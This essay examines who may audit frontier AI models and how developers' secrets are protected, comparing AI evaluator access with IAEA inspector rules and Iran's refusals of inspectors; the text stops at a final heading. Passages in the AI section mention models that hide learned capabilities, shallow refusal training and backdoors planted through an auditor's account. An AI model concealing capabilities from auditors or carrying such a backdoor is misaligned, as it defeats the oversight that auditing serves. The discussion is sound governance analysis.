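# Who may audit a frontier AI model, and how its proprietary details are protected

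## What a model audit looks at and what developers protect

An audit of an AI model is a check by outsiders on what the developer claims about the model's safety and security. The most important audits are of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a small number of companies build. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include access to non-public information in their definition of an audit. They argue that outsiders with only published material often cannot tell under what conditions a developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

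Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus because its engineers removed the relevant papers from the training data. An auditor asks the model several hundred virology questions and gets poor answers. The model may lack the knowledge, as the developer claims, or it may have learned the virology and then been trained to withhold it. To find out which, the auditor asks for a record showing which sources the engineers used to build the training set, what their filter looked for, and how much got past it. The auditor could settle the question with that record, but a competitor could use it to learn much of how the model was made, so the developer refuses to hand it over.

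### What each kind of information is worth

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An auditor with direct access to them can run tests that are impossible through questioning alone, such as changing the model's internal states mid-answer, or training it a little further to see whether a capability that seemed absent comes back. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without repeating the training, and could strip out its safety training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an attacker who breaks in through an auditor's account might also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in the developer's own copy.

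Training data is the text and other material from which the model learned. An auditor uses it to infer what dangerous knowledge the model may have picked up. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, sorts what a developer might disclose into three grades. The lowest is a list of excluded topics. The middle grade covers the share of dual-use material (material that serves both harmless and harmful ends) and an estimate of how much of it slipped past the filters. The highest covers a full breakdown of the dataset, the methods for selecting and generating data, and permission to run controlled searches on the dataset itself. The auditor in the virus example needs at least the middle grade, and needs the highest to check the developer's estimate. As of January 2026,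 no frontier company appeared to have gone beyond the lowest grade, because developers fear that competitors would copy their selection methods.

Training methods cover how engineers used the data, including how they taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The details matter to an auditor because this teaching can be superficial. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, observes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that behavioural training often leaves harmful capabilities accessible. Methods are also easy to take, and a rival with its own chips and staff could apply a good one at once. Much of the knowledge is unwritten. Charnock and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, which includes how engineers go about improving an AI agent and where they think their systems are weak. An auditor working in the building might pick it up from a conversation, and the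 developer could not take it back.

Internal evaluations are the developer's own tests of the model. A developer may disclose as little as a yes or no about the results. OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to rely on that statement. With full transcripts, an auditor could see whether a low score came from an incapable model or a weak test, and whether the developer had tested only the version with its safeguards switched on. But transcripts may contain details about particular pathogens or methods that bypassed the safeguards. Technical descriptions of the safeguards may also contain sensitive details, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a request. Leaking this information would help attackers more than competitors.

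A rival state could use all the details that developers protect. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), a report on a United Nations meeting in September, carried the Associated Press's description of the United States and China as "jostling for AI dominance". A government that sees AI as this kind of contest would consider stolen weights a national loss as well as a commercial one, and it may want to turn away an auditor whom the company would have let in.

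### How deep the access goes

Specialists distinguish three levels of access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model questions and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, for example through log-probabilities, which express how likely the model rates each possible next word, or through fine-tuning, which is further training on material the auditor supplies. White-box access gives a full view, including the weights, the activations (the model's internal signals as it works) and the gradients (the signals that guide changes to the weights in training). Even grey-box access can expose proprietary details, since a skilled outsider can use log-probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

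None of these depths covers information outside the model, such as data records, internal test reports or the instructions the developer attaches to the deployed product. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | Information outside the model | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
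| AL1 | Black-box, including versions from earlier in training and a version without safety training | Excluded and dual-use topics; the product's standing instructions and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the responses of the safety filters | Adds non-public settings and a detailed description of the internal test methods; nothing more on training data | At least 20 business days |
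| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients and full access to the safety filters | Adds the contents and selection of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The twenty days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, roughly a quarter of the time set for the lowest level. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

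The same paper labels AL1 "minimal information", which slightly understates it, because AL1 includes material on safeguards that the paper's own grading puts in the middle category. AL3 was largely a proposal when the paper came out, because no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. This account relies on public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further. During 2026, some developers began to admit embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

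A developer can, to some extent, trade one kind of access for another. If it is reluctant to share its data records, it can offer deeper access to the model and fewer documents. If it can give auditors only a week, extra documents are nearly useless because nobody will have time to read them. The trade has limits, because a backdoor may be very hard to find by questioning the model, even for an auditor who has the complete dataset.

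### The companies' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum set out the companies' position in August 2025. It said auditors should receive relevant documents, test results and sometimes controlled use of the model, but "only the minimum information necessary". It also said developers should protect training data and weights, and auditors should prove they can handle secrets before receiving any.

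The Forum's reasons are that few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely, and that their methods vary in quality. To repeat a developer's tests exactly, an outsider may also need techniques or infrastructure that the company cannot safely share, and detailed documentation of safeguards could help people defeat them. The Forum sees outside assessment as complementing a company's internal processes, never replacing them, and says developers bring assessors in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals".

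Much of this is hard to dispute. An auditor with careless security gives thieves a way in, and Charnock and colleagues, who want far more access than the Forum does, raise the same concern about login credentials sent over the internet. But the word "necessary" is a problem, because someone has to decide what an audit needs before the auditor has seen what is available. On the Forum's account, the developer in practice makes that decision. In the virus example, the developer might sincerely conclude that a list of excluded topics was enough.

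In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues propose reversing the default. Evaluators would get any additional information they ask for unless the developer refuses for a specific reason, which it would have to tell them. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator under strict terms might in some respects be a smaller leak risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to leave for a competitor. That seems right for know-how, but it does less to answer the worry about weights, because a single lapse is enough to leak them.

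### Four decisions

Disputes about audits tend to mix up four decisions: who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, what the auditor must keep secret, and who controls publication. Settling one doesn't settle the others. A developer could give full access to an auditor it chose for being agreeable, or accept a strict auditor and show it nothing useful. Financial auditors owe their clients confidentiality but still publish an opinion on the accounts, so a duty of secrecy need not stop an auditor from publishing its conclusion. At present, frontier developers have a lot of influence over all four decisions. They usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage and colleagues, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

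An auditor has a conflict of interest, even if they do nothing wrong, when they must judge impartially but have a stake in the verdict, such as a fee or a future job. A developer's own safety team has this conflict, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on such teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a release date. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace next year has it as well. The remedies Brundage and colleagues propose include compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Developers, for their part, worry that an auditor who also works for a competitor might unintentionally pass on their know-how.

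An auditor's access depends heavily on trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Unlike a patent, which grants exclusive rights for a fixed term in return for publishing the invention, a trade secret is protected only as long as it stays secret, and a competitor who independently arrives at the same method may use it. A developer that shows its data recipe to outsiders without binding them to confidentiality therefore risks losing its legal claim to the recipe as well as having it copied.

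Auditors are usually bound by a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which the recipient promises not to share the information or use it for anything beyond the agreed purpose. AI evaluators already sign these. The agreement lets the developer sue after a leak, but that does little to help if the model's weights have leaked. A court may also order disclosure despite the agreement. Charnock and colleagues note that after a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to produce its security consultant's report.

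To protect what auditors remember, the same paper proposes a cooling-off period before they may join a competitor. It cites the American rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from paid work for banks they have supervised. The parallel is loose because the banking rule addresses a conflict of interest, keeping examiners from going easy on a future employer. A developer that wants to protect its methods needs a bar on auditors working for other developers, which is a heavy restriction in a field with few qualified people.

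Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator show the developer a draft before publication and give it a narrow right to delete sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any deletion affects the conclusions. But they also list exit clauses as a way for developers to manage their risk. Such a clause would let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published, so it would have little need for the right to delete information.

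Contracts of this kind work when both sides answer to a common authority. Rival states have no such authority for AI, since no international body has the power to inspect frontier models worldwide. Governments are still discussing whether to create one. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to the summary in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026), the call proposes exploring an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Komaitis would prefer to link national testing institutes through common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models.

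That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to work out how to verify what models can do. ABC News reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need further research and testing. For any such arrangement, governments would have to make the same four decisions, beginning with whether a state may reject a particular inspector. States already have that right with nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly to protect industrial secrets.

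## How IAEA inspectors are chosen and bound to secrecy

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The agency also carries out checks, called safeguards, that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and ask about any missing material. The work brings foreign engineers into advanced factories, so governments have worried about industrial secrets since they first discussed inspections.

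### The bargain of the 1960s

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. It does not require members that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States and Britain, to admit inspectors.

West Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, but they were building nuclear industries to compete with the American and British ones. They feared that an inspector, perhaps from a competing country, would carry their industrial secrets home, while their competitors ran no such risk. In December 1967 the American and British governments each offered to open their own nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those that mattered directly to national security. The offers exposed American and British firms to the same risk as everyone else, and although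 this made theft no harder, it helped bring the main industrial countries into the treaty. The West German and Japanese governments both publicly stressed the offers' importance.

States are still unevenly exposed to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA also applied safeguards in all five of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states in 2024, but its conclusions about them covered only material in "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

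Several Western European states also objected because they already had a joint inspectorate in Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, and did not want the IAEA to displace it. When they signed the NPT, they gave notice that any agreement with the IAEA would have to leave Euratom's rights and obligations intact, according to the preamble of the resulting agreement, reproduced by Law Insider. Long bargaining followed over how the two inspectorates would work side by side. The European Commission (1979) described the outcome as a set of delicate compromises, including a formula for joint teams.

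Soon after the NPT took effect, the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 governments now sit, set up a committee to work out what the new safeguards agreements should contain. The committee's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), is usually called INFCIRC/153, after its document number. The Board asked the Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, to use it as the basis for negotiating the agreements with each state that had no nuclear weapons.

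### The right to refuse an inspector

Before 1970, the Agency's founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, had given inspectors a much stronger position, at least on paper. In states that received the Agency's help or asked for its safeguards, the Agency could designate inspectors "after consultation" with the government, which could object, but the Agency made the choice. Inspectors were to have access at all times to every place, record and person they needed.

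Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to get the state's consent to each inspector, where previously it had only to consult the state. If the state objects, the Agency must propose someone else. Paragraph 85 sets out the steps.

Suppose the IAEA wants to send Elena, a Chilean chemical engineer, to inspect a country that makes low-enriched uranium fuel for power stations. The Director General writes to the country's government with her name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant details. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts her, and it doesn't have to give a reason. If it accepts, the Director General may designate her as an inspector for that country and notifies the government.

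Even if the government misses its deadline to reply, Elena cannot go until it accepts her, because the Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted. Her visa could also delay her, since the state must grant it "as quickly as possible" but has no fixed deadline. Temporary designations are available only for the first inspections under a new agreement. The Agency makes them if the normal procedure looks unlikely to finish within 30 days of the agreement's start.

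Once Elena has her visa, the Agency normally gives the government at least a week's notice of a routine visit and names her as the inspector. The minimum is 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and the Agency may make some routine inspections without notice. Officials may accompany her through the plant as long as they don't delay or obstruct her. She may not operate the equipment or give orders to the staff.

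The government may object to Elena when she is proposed or "at any other time after a designation has been made". If it asks for her designation to end, the Director General must immediately confirm the withdrawal. The right to remove her later matters more than the right to refuse her at the outset, because by then the government knows what kind of questions she asks. Iran has both refused proposed inspectors and had existing designations withdrawn.

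### What the inspector does not get to see

Vetoing Elena does little to protect a secret if her replacement will see the same things, so other parts of INFCIRC/153 limit what any inspector sees. The general rule is that the Agency may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. The Frontier Model Forum used almost the same wording in 2025 to describe what AI auditors should receive. On routine inspections, Elena may read the plant's accounting and operating records, but she may go only to "strategic points", places that the Agency and the state have agreed on in advance because measurements there are enough to track the nuclear material.

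Paragraph 8 lets a state ask the Agency to examine design information that the state regards as particularly sensitive, such as drawings of the plant, on the state's premises. Elena would read the drawings in an office in that country and could return to them later. The Agency's headquarters in Vienna would hold no copy, so a thief could not steal them from there. However, a colleague who doubted her reading of a drawing would have to travel to check it.

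Only the state can ask for this, so the company that owns the secret has to go through its government. In the United States, under the Code of Federal Regulations, the nuclear regulator considers such requests from plant operators. It weighs the owner's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets. The regulator could therefore reject an operator's request before any inspector was involved.

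A state can also ask the Agency to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat call the enclosed area a "black-box" and note that inspectors normally stay outside it during routine inspections. The method works because uranium can be weighed. Suppose 500 kilograms enter the closed area in a month, 490 come out as product and 8 as waste, and the stock inside has not changed. An inspector then knows that 2 kilograms are unaccounted for and can ask why without learning how the process works. Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, later needed a more elaborate compromise because measurements at the boundary would not reveal some kinds of misuse.

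Little of this carries over directly to AI, because an auditor can't determine the contents of a training set or the reliability of a safeguard by weighing what goes in and what comes out. The principle may still be useful where an auditor's question is narrow enough to answer without access to the sensitive part.

### Acceptance by silence and managed access

INFCIRC/153 focused on material that states had declared and gave inspectors limited means of looking for hidden material. According to an IAEA booklet, the Board approved a second model text, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997, mainly so that the Agency could also give assurance about undeclared activities. States choose whether to adopt it. By the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), and another 12 had signed it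 but not brought it into force.

Article 11 of the Model Additional Protocol makes acceptance the default when a state does not answer. After the Board approves an inspector, the Director General notifies the state, which has three months to reject the inspector before the designation takes effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule with a 30-day limit.

Suppose the Director General sends the notice about Elena by registered mail on 1 March. The government is considered to have received it seven days later, on 8 March, and has until 8 June to reject her. After that, it has one month from the Agency's request to issue her a visa, which must allow several entries and last at least a year. A reluctant government can therefore keep Elena waiting for a little over four months. The older text, INFCIRC/153, has a shorter limit of 30 days, but under it a government that doesn't answer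 can keep her waiting indefinitely.

The state can still reject Elena within the three months or have her designation withdrawn later, but it can no longer block her by doing nothing. Each refusal now leaves a dated written record, so the Director General can count refusals and show them to the Board.

The Protocol also changes Elena's visits. The Agency can ask to see places that may have no nuclear material to weigh, such as research sites and workshops that make specialised equipment. It normally gives 24 hours' notice. If Elena is already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection, two hours can be enough for another building there, and in exceptional cases the notice may be shorter. This wider access gives inspectors more chances to see something secret, and weighing material at a boundary does not help protect secrets in a workshop.

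Article 7 of the Protocol allows managed access, an inspection in which the host may restrict what the inspector sees, provided that the inspector can still answer the question at issue. A state can request it to prevent the spread of information that would help someone build weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. The state may tell the Agency in advance where it expects to request managed access.

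Suppose the IAEA wants to know whether a workshop is secretly making parts for uranium enrichment, and the owner says it makes turbine parts by a confidential method. Under an arrangement called managed access, the government might have the owner cover the control panels and put away the drawings, then let an inspector look at the finished parts and swab surfaces for traces of uranium. If that settles the question, the method stays secret. But the covers can't hide what the inspector most needs to see, because managed access must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is there.

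It is hard to decide when that point has been reached. The Agency must make arrangements if the state asks for them, and no neutral party is in the workshop to settle a disagreement. Elena can argue, but she cannot pull off the cover. Her leverage is that the Agency can leave the question open in its findings. An honest state will usually want to avoid that, but a state with something to hide may prefer it to an answer.

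States can also negotiate different wording. The UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2005) contains the text that Britain signed in 1998. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain did not have to prove that it lacked a weapons programme, so its Article 7 omits the phrase about credible assurance. Managed access under that article only had to let the Agency resolve questions about Britain's declarations. Either the British government or Euratom could reject an inspector. Britain has since left Euratom, and a newer protocol took effect at the end of 2020.

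### Secrecy inside the Agency

IAEA inspectors learn information that a competitor would pay for. Their duty of secrecy starts with Article VII of the agency's Statute, which forbids the Director General and staff to disclose any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their work. They may not take instructions from any government, including their own, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

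The Statute does not cover what happens when an inspector leaves, but a 1975 text of the IAEA staff regulations did. Staff could not pass on unpublished information except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They could not use it for private gain at any time, and they needed written approval to publish anything based on it. These obligations continued after they left the Agency. The Board approved a revised version in June 2002, which the IAEA published as *The Staff Regulations of the Agency*. The 1975 text did not bar former inspectors from working for a competitor, whereas the cooling-off period that Charnock and colleagues propose for AI evaluators would.

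The IAEA is supposed to share information internally on a need-to-know basis. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires it to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The Agency may give specific information about a state only to the Board and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, and only as far as the Agency's task requires. If an inspector records how much material a plant processes, an analyst checking that plant's accounts may see the figure, but a colleague who works on another country is not entitled to it.

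Article 15 of the Additional Protocol also requires the Agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information. The regime must cover how such information is handled, staff employment terms, and the procedure after a breach or alleged breach. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The treaty texts leave practical details, such as how staff mark and store a classified file, to the Agency's internal rules. A state that signs the Protocol therefore relies partly on rules that the Board can change later.

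Around 2021, more than 900 people from 95 countries worked on IAEA safeguards, according to Aparo's *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification*. For almost any state, some of these people will come from a rival country. The IAEA Statute directs the Agency to recruit from as many parts of the world as it can without lowering its standards. This breadth makes it harder for one government to control the inspectorate, but it also gives every government a reason to worry about someone in it.

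An inspector who leaked secrets would face workplace discipline. According to FICSA, the federation of international civil servants' associations, international organisations usually hold a hearing before an internal committee and impose a penalty if the committee finds misconduct. Penalties range from a note on the person's file to summary dismissal. Dismissal would end a serving inspector's career, but it is no threat to someone who has already resigned. The lifelong duty of secrecy is therefore weakest for former inspectors, who are also the people a competitor would be most likely to approach with an offer.

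The IAEA cannot imprison an inspector who leaks secrets, because its member states gave it no criminal courts or police. A state might prosecute under its own secrecy laws if it had the inspector in custody, but Article XV of the Statute gives staff the immunities they need to work independently. A court might first need the Agency to waive that immunity for something the inspector did on duty. Without immunity, a government could arrest an inspector as a spy for taking a measurement it disliked. The harder case is an inspector who takes a secret home to a government that wanted it. Immunity matters little there, because that government could prosecute but would not want to.

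The state that lost the secret can make a claim against the Agency. Under paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153, the two sides settle claims for damage from safeguards according to international law. Compensation might be worthwhile if the stolen secret was a manufacturing process.

The Board is a weaker point in the system. Its members represent their own governments and may receive specific information about an inspected state, but the secrecy clause in Article VII, which covers the Director General and the staff, does not mention them. The limit in paragraph 5 on what the Agency may give the Board is therefore important.

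The inspected state also has considerable power over publication. Under the Agency's 1965 rules, the Board could decide on its own to publish a summary list of the items under safeguards. Under INFCIRC/153, the Board can publish even summarised information about a state's nuclear material only if the states concerned agree. The Agency publishes its broad conclusions each year, but very little of the evidence behind them.

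### When refusals continue

The right to refuse an inspector lets a government that suspects Elena of working for a foreign intelligence service keep her out without proving it, which the secrecy rules cannot do. Proving it might expose the government's own sources, and the Agency would be a poor judge of the evidence. The right also made it easier for governments to accept inspections. But it does much less to protect a particular secret, such as a manufacturing process, because other inspectors can still come. The black box and managed access protect such a secret better because they apply to every inspector.

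A government's veto over inspectors can lower the quality of inspections. The government could use it to exclude the people who know its plants best, or everyone of a given nationality. Neither INFCIRC/153 nor the Protocol expressly forbids this, and each refusal taken alone is within the government's rights.

Paragraph 9 provides a check on abuse. If a state repeatedly refuses inspectors and this "would impede the inspections", the Director General can refer the matter to the Board, which considers it "with a view to appropriate action". Both conditions are loose. The paragraph doesn't define how many refusals count as repeated, and a state can argue that its refusals impede nothing as long as the Agency has other inspectors to send. That argument is easier to make when the inspectorate is large, but losing two or three specialists might seriously weaken the work at an enrichment plant even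 if dozens of other inspectors remained available.

"Appropriate action" is not defined either, but the Board has specific powers elsewhere in INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to act without delay if the action is essential and urgent for verifying that no material has gone to weapons. Accepting more inspectors could be such an action. The state cannot delay by starting a formal dispute, although it may take most other disagreements to a three-member tribunal whose decisions bind both sides.

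Paragraph 19 goes further by letting the Board find that the Agency is unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, without having to prove that any has. This is the right test for a state that obstructs inspectors, because obstruction may be why there is no proof. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to offer reassurance. It may then report the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through it. For persistent violations, the Agency's General Conference, in which all members sit, can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

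The Board decides such matters by a simple majority of those present and voting, so no single country can block a finding. However, the states most advanced in nuclear technology have reserved seats, and they are also likely to have the most industrial secrets to protect. A state that has asked the Board to consider a question about its agreement may join the discussion. If the case goes to the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

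Suspending assistance would hurt a country that depends on the Agency for equipment or training, but it would have little effect on one with a complete nuclear industry of its own. None of these measures would put Elena back in the plant, because the Board can demand that a state accept inspectors and can report it for refusing, but cannot appoint a particular inspector over the state's objection.

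## Iran's refusals of individual inspectors

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, follows the INFCIRC/153 model. Iran has repeatedly used its right to object to inspectors since the mid-2000s. The public record of these refusals is probably incomplete, because the IAEA treats the details of inspector designation as confidential and outsiders usually hear of a refusal only when Iran or the agency announces it.

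### January 2007

In December 2006 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and ordered it to suspend uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 to make reactor fuel or, at higher levels, material for weapons. Iran's parliament responded with a bill requiring the government to revise its cooperation with the IAEA, according to AFP's *IAEA asks Iran to reverse decision* (2007).

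In a letter the Agency received on 17 January 2007, Iran refused 10 inspectors proposed as replacements for departing staff and objected to 38 whom Iran had previously accepted, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Press reports mentioned only the 38. *Iran Bars 38 IAEA Inspectors* (McDonough, 2007) reported the Iranian foreign minister's explanation that the Agency had submitted a list and Iran was entitled to reject names on it. This made the decision sound like ordinary screening of new inspectors, although most of those on the list were already designated.

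Iran Watch's *After Banning 38 IAEA Inspectors from Entering the Country* (2007) quotes the government's spokesman calling the decision "routine and legal". Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007) reproduces an interview in which an anonymous Iranian diplomat told the news agency IRNA that inspectors from countries behind the sanctions resolution would stay out until those countries changed their policy. He added that Iran had earlier asked for the blacklisting of a Belgian inspector, whom he accused of leaking Iran's confidential information to other countries and the media. Security Council Report's *February 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) also noted reports that Iran had expelled the leader of the IAEA mission, but the Agency's own account that month did not mention an expulsion.

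The Agency expressed regret on 23 January and asked Iran to reconsider. It warned that it would have less flexibility and use its resources less efficiently, but did not claim that inspections would stop. Fleming (2007), in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, said enough inspectors remained to do the work. If the diplomat's figure of more than 200 inspectors for Iran was right, the 38 were less than a fifth of the total. A month later Iran had not replied, and the Agency could still verify that no declared nuclear material had gone missing.

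The timing was still awkward, because Iran had shortened the list of available inspectors just before the Agency came to depend more on in-person visits. Iran was preparing to start up a much larger enrichment plant at Natanz, and in late January it declined to let the Agency monitor the plant remotely. The Agency accepted frequent visits as a temporary substitute until the plant had more than 500 centrifuges.

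### June 2010

On 10 June 2010 Iran objected to two more inspectors. The IAEA's statement *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) does not give Iran's reason. The Agency expressed full confidence in both inspectors' professionalism and impartiality and insisted that its 31 May report on Iran was "fully accurate", so the dispute was evidently about what the Agency had reported.

The Agency announced no loss of inspection work this time, and two inspectors were few compared with the 48 in 2007. But removing even a few inspectors over a report may do disproportionate harm, because an inspector who could lose access over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften the next one. An AI auditor has a similar reason if the developer can replace it after a critical assessment.

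### September 2023

Relations had worsened by 2023. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and the Agency was asking about uranium particles it had found at undeclared sites. In March 2023 they issued a joint statement promising a "spirit of collaboration", but on 16 September Iran withdrew the designations of several experienced inspectors, having recently removed one other.

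Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced the decision the same day. He said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", but did not give the number of inspectors.

Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in October that Iran had refused the inspectors because they came from three European countries that had behaved harshly towards it in political matters, as quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). He did not accuse the inspectors of wrongdoing. Grossi called the link between an inspector's nationality and a government's statements "extreme and unjustified", and Iran's stance unprecedented. The claim that it was unprecedented is doubtful, since the anonymous diplomat had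 made the same link in 2007, although in 2023 a senior official made it openly.

Grossi wrote that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but he based his criticism on Iran's other commitments. The agreement also obliges Iran to cooperate so that safeguards work, and Iran had repeated that promise in March. IAEA inspectors take no instructions from their own governments, so a state that punishes them for their governments' opinions treats them as national representatives. Three days later, France, Germany, Britain and the United States backed Grossi in the *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors*, published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2023).

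Iran responded in June 2024 that the withdrawals had no effect on inspections. It told the Agency's members that 120 inspectors still had designations for Iran and that it had accepted 14 new ones since the previous October (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2024).

This count weights every inspector equally. Suppose, for illustration, that the core group had 12 members and Iran removed four. The full list would shrink by about 3 per cent, but the Agency would lose a third of the people it most wanted to send to the enrichment plants.

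Those plants are hard to learn. They enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines connected in groups called cascades. By June 2025 Iran had 125 full-sized cascades at three plants, with more than 20,000 centrifuges of four types, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The operators also kept changing the plants. On 12 June 2025, for example, Iran gave notice that it would put newer machines into six cascades at its Fordow plant and enrich uranium from 5 to 20 per cent in another part of the plant. The Agency has to work out what such a change makes possible and which checks it needs first. In 2023 it also had to judge Iran's explanation for particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, close to weapons grade, at one of the declared plants. A newly accepted inspector with sound general training might need many visits before they could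 do either.

It is harder to show what the Agency failed to do as a result. Grossi said the withdrawals had affected the planning and conduct of the Agency's work and had directly harmed its ability to inspect the enrichment plants. He listed no cancelled inspections, and inspectors were still visiting all three plants in the weeks before the war of June 2025. The withdrawals probably reduced how much the inspectors understood during their visits.

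### Papers from Fordow

After finishing a visit to Iran's Fordow plant on 14 May 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information questionnaire to Vienna. A state uses this document to describe a facility to the IAEA. The inspectors had used the pages on site and should have returned them to the IAEA's working area at the plant.

The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day expressing regret for the oversight. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow. On 14 August, Iran described the inspectors' actions as a breach of the safeguards agreement and objected to their continued designation. The IAEA called this unjustified. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it said that the pages described some of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised security,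 and that the incident "did not involve any breach of confidentiality".

The Agency admits that its staff mishandled sensitive papers, but the two sides disagree about whether that was a breach. No public evidence shows that anyone outside the Agency saw the pages during the 12 days they were missing, but the Agency was judging its own staff, and no outsider appears to have checked its conclusion. Iran's conduct is also open to question, because it waited 11 weeks after getting the pages back to object, and did so on the same day that it proposed new restrictions on inspections. Still, a government whose plant has just been bombed understandably cares who had a description of the inside.

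Iran's other complaints about secrecy are weaker. An unnamed official made the charge against the Belgian inspector, and the published interview contains no evidence for it. In the 2024 communication, Iran accused the Agency of relying on false documents supplied by Israel, which concerns what the Agency receives, not what it discloses. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran wrote to the Agency in November 2026 about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran asked the Agency to make sure that nobody disclosed or exploited what the Agency knew. This fear was about future disclosures, but it was reasonable, because such a sum could tempt a former inspector, whom the Agency can no longer dismiss.

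It is undisputed that the Agency's quarterly reports on Iran leak. They are confidential when the Agency sends them to member states, yet journalists often have them within hours. On 13 November 2026, both the Associated Press and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quoted from that day's report. Neither named its source, which could have been a delegation from any government that received the report. The harm is limited, because the Board often releases these reports within a week or two. But the leaks show that information can get out after inspectors pass it on, and vetoing inspectors does not prevent that.

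### From refusing inspectors to refusing inspections

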